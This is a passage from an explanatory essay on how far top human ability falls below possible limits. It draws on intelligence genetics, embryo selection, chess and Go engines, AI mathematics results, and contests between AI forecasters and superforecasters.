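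But this evidence comes from people within a few SDs of one another. The same reasoning applied to height, which has an SD of about 7 centimetres, would allow a person nearly 9 metres tall. Weight grows with the cube of height and bone strength only with the square, so that person's legs would break. Brains would similarly be limited by wiring, energy and the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal.

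Variants also have side effects. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues studied about 270,000 people and found that variants linked to higher test scores overlapped with those for longer life and a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, but also with those for autism. Most of the known side effects are therefore good. This weakens the objection for a gain of one or two SDs, but it is little evidence about a gain of thirty SDs.

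Errors in estimating the variants' effects would greatly reduce the gain, even if those effects did add up. Suppose geneticists built a genome by choosing whichever version of each variant seemed better, and were right 60 per cent of the time. A person with that genome would have 1.2*N* favourable copies instead of 2*N*, and the gain would fall from 141 SDs to 28.

### What breeders have achieved

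Breeders have moved many traits far outside their original range. The longest breeding experiment began in Illinois in 1896 and selects maize for oil and protein content. After more than 100 generations, the strains with the most and least oil differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation, according to the geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes. The high-oil strain's oil content was still rising. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay nearly one a day.

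These results show that a population's genes can produce individuals beyond its current best. They don't show that every trait has this much room to increase, since a kernel can store more oil without having to work differently. The maize breeders also reached a limit when selecting for less oil, because oil content can't fall below zero.

In other cases, selection has harmed the animals. Broiler chickens have become more than four times as large since 1957, and Nautilus cites their growth as a model for what selection might do to intelligence. But in 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed 51,000 British broilers and found that more than a quarter walked badly at about 40 days old. Dairy cows became less fertile as milk yields rose, until breeders began selecting for fertility as well.

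Selection does not always cause harm. In 1996 Kenneth Weber reported that he had bred large populations of fruit flies for 100 generations to fly against the wind. Their average speed rose from about 2 to 170 centimetres per second, and they competed almost as well as unselected flies. Large populations help because breeders can choose strictly without mating close relatives.

A few experiments have selected for learning or brain size, which makes them more relevant. From the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats according to how many errors they made in a maze. Within about seven generations the "bright" and "dull" lines hardly overlapped, but they diverged little after that. In 1949 Lloyd Searle found that the bright rats did worse than the dull ones on some other tasks and that the lines also differed in how hungry and fearful they were, so the bright rats' success in Tryon's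 maze was only partly due to intelligence.

In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations the brains differed by about 9 per cent, and large-brained females did better on a numerical test. They also had smaller guts, and large-brained pairs had 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2003) found that the larvae of fruit flies bred for learning competed less well when food was short. Both drawbacks would matter in the wild, but results from underfed larvae are weak evidence about people with enough food.

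Results from animal breeding make it plausible that selection could raise human ability by several standard deviations, but they cannot show how large a gain would bring serious side effects. Breeders also discard animals that turn out badly, which nobody could do with children.

### Choosing one embryo from many

In *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and place one or more embryos in the womb. They can first take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the best genes for it. Their formula amounts to

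gain = *k* × 7.5 IQ points

Here *k* is how many SDs the best of *n* embryos is above the average embryo, and 7.5 points is the SD of the genetic differences between siblings. The 7.5 assumes a heritability of 0.5, at which genes account for 112.5 of the total IQ variance of 225. About half of that genetic variance is between children of the same parents, and the square root of that half, 56.25, is 7.5.

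| Embryos to choose from | *k* | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

The table assumes that geneticists can predict the genetic part of IQ without error, that the chosen embryo survives, and that parents select only for IQ. The gain from each extra embryo shrinks quickly, because each step up the bell curve is rarer than the last. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain. Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples to obtain such figures, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on their paper.

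Nautilus gives a larger estimate of 15 or more IQ points from selecting among about ten embryos. Even with perfect prediction, a gain of 15 points would require a heritability of about 0.84.

Repeated selection could achieve much more. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and start again. Shulman and Bostrom call this iterated embryo selection. Each round would take months instead of decades. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that choosing one embryo in ten would add less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten, because variation would run out. To avoid the harm from inbreeding, the process would need many donors or would have to use some of its selection to remove the harmful variants that inbreeding exposes. Either would make the children less closely related to their parents.

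Iterated selection depends on making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which was based on the science of 2016 and 2017, the independent writer Gwern thought iterated selection was more than ten years away and might never reach clinics. He also noted that the effects of raising a trait by many standard deviations are unknown.

### What companies can predict

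Real predictions are far less accurate than the table assumes. If *r* is the correlation between a polygenic score and IQ, with family background removed, the gain becomes

gain = *k* × *r* × 15/√2

The √2 is there because siblings' scores vary less than strangers' scores. With perfect knowledge of the genes, *r* is √0.5 and the formula gives the same figures as Shulman and Bostrom's.

All of a couple's embryos share the same family background, so its effects have to be excluded when testing a score. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to check whether the sibling with the higher score does better.

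Herasight, a company that began selling embryo screening publicly in 2025, has tested its intelligence score within families. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports an effect of about 0.40 in comparisons between families and 0.36 within them. If that is right, the score keeps nine-tenths of its predictive power among siblings. It kept only 64 per cent of its strength in a sample of black Americans, so the gain from selection would be smaller for parents of African descent.

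*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more sceptical. Using a large study of siblings, it estimates that scores based on common variants could explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, and that the scores then available explained 4.9 per cent. The formula converts these estimates into gains in IQ.

| Basis of the estimate | *r* | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
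|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the genes | 0.71 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Ceiling of 33% of variance, from unrelated people (Gwern) | 0.57 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Ceiling of 14%, from siblings | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Herasight's result within families | 0.36 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Earlier score explaining 4.9% | 0.22 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Companies claim gains in the same range. A reader commenting on Aporia's article found that Herasight's online calculator gave an estimate of about 7 IQ points for choosing the best of ten embryos. The forum post *How to Make Superbabies* gives a gain of 3 to 7 points for Heliospect, a rival company.

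An *r* of 0.36 corresponds to 13 per cent of the variance, so Herasight seems to have come close to the supposed ceiling of 14 per cent. Either its score is nearly as good as one based on common variants can be, or the ceiling is too low. The second is quite possible, because large genetic studies often use short, unreliable tests, which make genes seem to matter less. But Herasight validated its own product and its model is proprietary, so researchers who don't sell the test need to confirm its figure.

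The sceptical article adds that a 6-point gain is smaller than the 8 points by which one person's score typically changes between two tests. Retest errors cancel out over many children, so a real gain would still show in their average score. But because individual scores vary this much, parents could not tell whether selection had worked. At Herasight's accuracy, the chosen child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three.

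Losses during IVF reduce the gain further. Patients typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern estimated that selecting with the best score available in 2016 would add about 3 points if parents could choose freely among ten embryos, but only 0.39 or 0.68 points in two groups of real patients. Better scores would raise those figures but would not prevent the losses.

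Most companies also sell disease predictions. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes a modelling study in which choosing among ten embryos usually lowered the risk of a disease by a very small and highly uncertain amount.

All these gains are calculated from data on people conceived in the usual way. The first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in 2020, so no such child is old enough for adult ability to be measured. In 2021 the European Society of Human Genetics called the practice unethical, partly because nobody had done clinical research on whether it worked. A proper trial would have to choose some couples' embryos at random and follow the children for about twenty years, and few couples who want selection would agree to a random choice.

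### Does more ability still help at the top?

Extra ability seems to remain useful even among the most able people, so raising the limit of human ability could still matter. Starting in 1971, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave a university entrance test to children of about 12 or 13 in the United States and followed the high scorers into middle age. Nautilus reports that within the top 1 per cent, the highest-scoring group were six times as likely as the lowest-scoring group to hold a patent, 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science or mathematics, and almost eight times as likely to have a permanent post in those fields at a leading university.

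The multiples may be too large. Hsu's technical paper presents the study's results as odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in probability when an outcome is common. If 2 per cent of the lowest group had such a doctorate, an odds ratio of 18 would mean that 27 per cent of the highest group did, about 13 times as many. Hsu also says the highest group scored at the level of 1 in 10,000. The top fifth of the top 1 per cent begins at 1 in 500, so if he is right, the sample must have had unusually many very high scorers.

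High-scoring children may have received more encouragement and faster teaching, which could explain part of their success. Universities have a fixed number of permanent posts, so winning one shows an advantage over rivals but doesn't measure how much more the winner discovers. Patents are better evidence of useful work, though many are worth little. Still, the results contradict the common idea that ability makes no difference beyond an IQ of about 120.

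Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) tested that idea in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* They combined four long-running studies, with 48,558 people in total, from Britain and the United States and looked at education, work, health and social life. They found almost no sign of a point beyond which more ability stopped helping or began to do harm. Their samples represented whole populations, which avoids the selection problems of a talent search but means that only about 66 people would be expected to have IQs above 145.

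A Swedish study seems to point the other way. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners*, Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared about 59,000 men's scores on a military test taken at 18 or 19 with their later earnings. Average ability rose with pay up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at roughly one SD above the mean. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

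This finding shows how able top earners are, not how much ability raises a person's chance of becoming one. Suppose 1,000 men have an IQ of 115 and ten have an IQ of 145, and that 1 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second become top earners. The top earners will then be ten men with an IQ of 115 and one with an IQ of 145, averaging about 118, even though the higher IQ made success ten times as likely. The military test also gave the same top mark to everyone in about the top 4 per cent, so it cannot distinguish a very able man from an exceptional one.

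The Swedish result is good evidence that luck, family and other traits decide who earns the most, but it is weak evidence about science, where pay is a poor measure of contribution. The psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent scientists for a book published in 1952, and Hsu puts their median at about 4 SDs above average in both verbal and mathematical ability. Roe converted their scores to an IQ scale only roughly, but the scientists were clearly much more able than Sweden's top earners.

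None of these studies includes anyone more able than the most able living people, so any estimate of the value of another 5 or 10 SDs is an extrapolation. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on *Superintelligence*, one participant argued that even someone 3 SDs above von Neumann could not be an expert in every field. Such a person might master any one field faster than anybody else, but would still have only one lifetime to study.

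## Chess, Go and mathematics: the margin above the best humans

Nobody can study a person more able than von Neumann, but programs now play some games far better than any human, and games have exact scoring. If the best programs barely pass the world champions and then stop improving, the champions were probably close to the task limit, the best result any player could reach. That is roughly what happened in draughts, but in chess and Go, programs kept improving after they passed the best humans.

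### Elo ratings

Chess organisations express a player's strength as an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected share of the points is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With a gap of 400 rating points, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, the stronger player would score about 91 points and the weaker one 9, a ratio of about ten to one. Every further 400 rating points multiplies the ratio by ten, so a gap of 800 gives a ratio of 100 to 1.

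*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, gives a beginner's rating as about 800 and an average player's as 1500. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any human, 2882, in May 2014. By late 2026 his rating had fallen to 2804, but he still led the world ranking, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*.

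### Chess engines and perfect play

Chess programs, or engines, have much higher ratings. The 2020 figure below comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The blitz figure, for games of about two minutes a side, comes from CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that plays engines against one another. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) gives the figure for Fischer Random, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order.

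| Rating list | Top engine's rating | Lead over 2882 | Points a 2882 player would expect from 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish list, July 2020 | 3558 | 676 | 2.0 |
| Blitz, May 2026 | 3792 | 910 | 0.5 |
| Fischer Random, February 2026 | 4103 | 1,221 | 0.1 |

The last two columns compare engine ratings with human ratings, although the two are on different scales. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on a list would not change its predictions. Linking the lists would require many games between engines and humans, and the humans would lose nearly all of them. The two top ratings from 2026 differ by 311 points, although both belong to recent versions of the Stockfish engine. Most of that difference probably comes from the form of chess and the set of opponents. Engines are clearly stronger than Carlsen, but the margin could easily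 be a few hundred points larger or smaller than the table shows.

The distance from the best engine to perfect play is even harder to estimate, though it is known in draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* recounts that in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team found a strategy that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, winning four games, losing two and drawing 33. In 1994 he drew all six games of their second match before illness forced him to withdraw. Tinsley lost only two of these 45 games, so he cannot have been far from the task limit, at least at avoiding losses. A perfect player might still be better at setting traps for weaker opponents.

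Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, while estimates for chess are around 10⁴⁴, so nobody expects to solve chess in the same way. AI Impacts knows of no upper bound on chess performance. In 2011 the computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used a chess engine to measure the average size of players' mistakes and compared it with their ratings. Extrapolating to a player who made no mistakes gave a rating of about 3600. But a player with no mistakes on this measure is only as good as the engine used, and engines have since passed 3600 on their own rating lists.

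From the normal starting position, the best chess engines draw nearly all their games with one another, so organisers often make them start from lopsided positions. Most experts think that perfect chess ends in a draw, so these results suggest that the engines have little room left to improve in ordinary chess, though two engines with the same blind spot would also draw. If the best engine played 100 games against a perfect opponent, drawing 80 and losing 20, it would score 40 points, and the formula would put the perfect player only 70 Elo points higher. With 98 draws and two losses, the gap would be 7 points.

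### One margin on two scales

On the Elo scale, Carlsen's record is 2,082 points above a beginner, and the best engine of 2020 was 676 points above that, so he had covered about 75 per cent of the distance from beginner to engine. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* similarly argues that the best human chess players are closer to optimal play than to the median human.

Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity called strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. If a beginner's strength is 1, Carlsen's is about 160,000 and the engine's about 7.9 million. On that scale Carlsen had covered only 2 per cent of the distance from beginner to engine. The two scales describe the same players and results, and nothing in the game makes one more correct than the other. For the same reason, Ord notes, one can describe the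 progress of chess programs as linear or exponential.

The choice of scale matters in other fields too. A player who makes a serious mistake on 1 move in 100 is 99 per cent accurate, and one who makes a serious mistake on 1 in 1,000 is 99.9 per cent accurate. These accuracies differ by only 0.9 percentage points, but the first player gets through 60 moves without a serious mistake 55 per cent of the time and the second 94 per cent of the time. Someone who says humans are "close to" or "far from" a limit should therefore say what a further improvement would achieve.

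### Go programs since 2016

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and human champions turned out to have much more to learn about it than about draughts. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo astonished the commentators with move 37 of the second game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000.

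A later version of AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from the rules and games against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, which corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points.

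AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, while no human Go player has passed 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Taken literally, this gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Only games between programs can produce such a rating, because humans would lose every game, so the comparison has the same weakness as in chess. Handicaps give a more direct measure. In 2018 Ke Jie lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite a two-stone head start, a large advantage between professionals.

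These programs are not perfect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a free program stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games by creating large circular groups of stones that KataGo evaluated wrongly. Human experts could learn the method, and an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program. The task limit in Go must therefore be higher than the level of the programs that beat every champion.

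### What professionals learned from the programs

Any gap between champions and programs could come from missing knowledge or from limits of the brain. Go can help separate these two causes, because professionals suddenly got access to better knowledge while their brains stayed the same.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, they had KataGo choose the best move, then estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's choice would win 55 per cent of the time and the professional's 52 per cent, the professional's move scores 97.

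The scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* summarises an earlier study by Choi and others that found a similar pattern. Moves improved by more than half a percentage point within a year of the release of a free program in early 2017, and by about two points in under two years. Younger players gained the most. Two points per move is a lot, because a player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves and the losses accumulate.

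Players also became better at playing new moves. Shin and colleagues counted a move as new if it produced a sequence that no earlier game in their database contained. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones before the programs arrived, and only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

Memorising the program's moves does not appear to explain all of this improvement. It remained when the researchers removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence never played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

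These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. But KataGo judged the moves, and many professionals now study with KataGo or similar programs, so some of the gain may come from adopting its style. In a separate comparison, Korean professionals doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This is only moderate support for the view that the programs caused the improvement, because a small group can easily fail to show a real gain.

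During the long flat period, professionals studied full-time and had excellent records of earlier games, yet they missed moves that they could use once they saw them. This may have been because they had all learned from the same masters and the same openings, much like the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment that settled too early on one approach. This is speculation, and human moves did gradually come closer to those a program would choose over the past 300 years.

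Chess shows no such jump. *Computers and chess masters* found that the moves of elite players had improved fairly steadily over four decades, with no clear acceleration when engines based on neural networks appeared. Chess players had been learning from strong engines since the 1990s, so they may have had less to learn from the newer ones. But *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes ideas extracted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other games, that human games did not seem to contain. Four grandmasters studied examples and then solved more positions of the same kind than before, though the study had no comparison group.

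Part of the gap before 2016 therefore came from missing knowledge. This was probably the smaller part, since professionals who have trained with the programs for years still cannot beat them in normal play.

### Do the machines win only by search and spending?

A common objection is that programs win by examining enormous numbers of positions, so their victories tell us little about intelligence. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for the first part of this objection. When its neural network chose moves without looking ahead, it was rated 3,055, well below the best humans. Search added another 2,130 points. AlphaGo Zero also needed 29 million practice games, while a professional who played three serious games a day for thirty years would play about 33,000.

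Most of the expense of a chess engine is in training it. Once trained, an engine can beat Carlsen without a data centre. The CCRL testers adjust their time limits to the speed of an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013 (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*).

If search finds better moves, those moves exist, so the objection about search does not change the distance between human play and the task limit. It matters more for the biological limit, because a brain cannot examine thousands of positions a second. A champion could be close to the best that a human brain can do and still be far from perfect play. However, the improvement after 2016 shows that Go professionals had not yet reached the biological limit.

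### How long machines took to cross the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. If so, we might expect a machine that reached the level of a weak human to pass the best human soon afterwards. AI Impacts tested this using the history of games.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner strength in 1957 to passing the highest human rating in 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Draughts programs took about 38 years to cross the same range. Go programs took more than 30 years, ending in 2017, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). The early dates are rough because the first programs seldom played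 rated games.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the human range is large compared with the range of intelligence below it, and explicitly does not address how much lies above. It also cites a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Another of its examples is a 1957 study of laboratories, which found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

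People differ this much in ability although their brains are built almost identically. AI Impacts argues that this doesn't show that a small change in design can make a large difference. Every generation acquires harmful mutations, so people would vary in ability whether brains were easy or hard to improve. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding one would make it better.

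Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) accepts that mutations matter but finds the explanation incomplete, because the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. Part of the answer may be that mice cannot play chess. Chess ratings start near the level of the worst human players, so they leave out the abilities that every human has and a mouse lacks. The game results are therefore good evidence of a wide range in specialised skills but weak evidence about general intelligence.

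The long time programs took to cross the range of human skill in chess and Go also depended on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on the problem. Programs have recently progressed much faster in mathematics.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has no champion and no perfect score, so nobody can say how far the best mathematicians are from the task limit. But researchers can measure whether programs solve problems that experts find hard. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, asked mathematicians to write such problems, with answers a computer can check, for a test called FrontierMath. In July 2025 the best program solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the test's hardest section. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

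The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that its corrections addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the early failures may have been due to faulty problems. Those errors cannot explain a rise from 5 to nearly 98 per cent. The problems also come from many branches of mathematics, and a specialist in one would struggle with most of the others, so a program can beat any single mathematician on the whole test without beating the right specialist on each problem. Programs now solve nearly all of Tier 4, so it cannot show how much better they might become.

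Open problems avoid that ceiling, but someone has to check that the answer is right and new. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the program had found published solutions he had not known about. Programs have since solved some Erdős problems that really were open.

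*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several much larger claims from 2026. OpenAI says one of its models proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another program produced a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The paper also lists what it calls "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers.

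On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check is more reliable than a referee's reading, provided the formal statement matches the intended theorem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. By 7 October independent mathematicians had been able to examine the manuscripts for only a day, so it was not yet known how many were correct. Even if most of the results without formal proofs are wrong, the formally proved ones would show that mathematicians had left many provable theorems unproved.

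Mathematicians also have to choose which problems to solve. People posed the Navier–Stokes problem, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and Erdős's problems because the answers seemed likely to matter or to require new ideas. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that it is worth knowing, and mathematicians may need decades to agree on that. No measure comparable to chess's Elo rating exists for the quality of questions, so the evidence that programs have overtaken people is much stronger for finding proofs than for deciding what to prove.

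## Forecasting and persuasion: tests of a claimed human limit

Programs kept improving at chess and Go after they had passed the best humans. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to be rare outside games. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that machines beat people at chess because people are slow, and that speed matters little in most real tasks. They write that many of those tasks have a high "irreducible error", which is unavoidable because the outcome depends partly on chance, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit".

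They predict, for example, that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". If they are right, trained people are already close to the best performance either task allows, so greater intelligence would help little.

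The essay's argument is based on chance, but other obstacles would also limit any forecaster or persuader. Forecasters cannot use facts that nobody has revealed, such as a leader's private plan to resign, and persuaders face people who have reasons to resist.

### Brier scores and irreducible error

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 0.

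If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *f*,

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's mistake. For events with a true chance of 0.8, a perfect forecaster says 0.8 and expects a score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Better thinking can therefore lower the second forecaster's score by only 0.04 on average, because even a perfect forecaster expects 0.16.

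But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose someone learns from local records that half of these events really have a chance of 0.95 and the other half 0.65. The expected score falls to the average of 0.0475 and 0.2275, which is about 0.14. Part of the error that looked irreducible came from missing information. Good calibration cannot rule this out, because a forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time, and that was already true before anyone looked at the records.

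### Superforecasters against AI

The best forecasters, known as superforecasters, first attracted attention in tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Regular forecasters were therefore well short of the task limit, but it is harder to say whether superforecasters are close to it.

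The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Its questions cover only events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), found that the best models did worse than superforecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the human forecasts covered 200 questions and that each person answered 20.

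Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and usually require judgement about one-off events. Others are about how a data series, such as a share price, will change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters still led on both kinds of question in March 2026. By July the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. One, built by the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions, and 17 systems did so on data questions in preliminary results.

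"Indistinguishable" does not mean equal. For Cassi's system the P value was 0.41, so there could still be a real difference in either direction.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and have not competed since. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this. People and newer models have answered different questions, so the institute must estimate how the superforecasters would have done on the newer models' questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

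Market questions have a further problem, because entrants can see the market's current price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked 527 human and AI entrants. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Two forecasters who stay near the price will get similar scores, so a tie between them is weak evidence of equal judgement.

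### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

People and AI have competed more directly on the forecasting website Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the site's professional forecasters beat the bots in each of four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although one of the margins could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put the professionals ahead of the bots and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

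Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup with about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, reports that during the summer cup forecasters on the site gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning. An AI won on 5 September. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

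Luck can strongly affect the results of a fifty-question contest. Suppose every event has a true chance of 0.8, one forecaster always says 0.8 and another always says 0.7. On Brier scores, the worse forecaster would win about 19 per cent of fifty-question contests and about 3 per cent of those with 250 questions. Three AIs in the top five make a fluke less likely, but three independent wins would be stronger evidence, because the systems use similar language models and read much of the same news. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

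The contests also use mostly simple questions about what will happen, but governments and companies often want to know what would happen if they did something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these conditional questions, the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers think AI has since improved but still trails top superforecasters.

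Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people. The results so far are consistent with a tie, so they do not refute that prediction.

### How much better could forecasts get?

Daniel Reeves, who helped write a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasting has little room left to improve. The study compared markets, where people bet on outcomes, with very simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only about 3 per cent smaller for sports and 6 per cent smaller for film takings. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting.

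Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading example because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Always forecasting 50 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.25. The sports markets improved on that by only about 0.04 points, while Metaculus professionals, who answer mostly geopolitical questions, improve on it by 0.13. The professionals' remaining error is about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of it is due to chance.

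Alexander makes three rough guesses at the best possible forecasting performance, based on earlier gains in forecasting and on how far chess programs have surpassed human champions. By these guesses, when a market prices events at 50 per cent and they go on to happen, the best possible forecaster would have given them an average probability of between 54 and 62 per cent. If that forecaster is well calibrated, the Brier score would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. He calls the calculations napkin maths, and the chess comparison in particular has little to do with politics. Still, he thinks it about 70 per cent likely that AI will end up far ahead of top humans.

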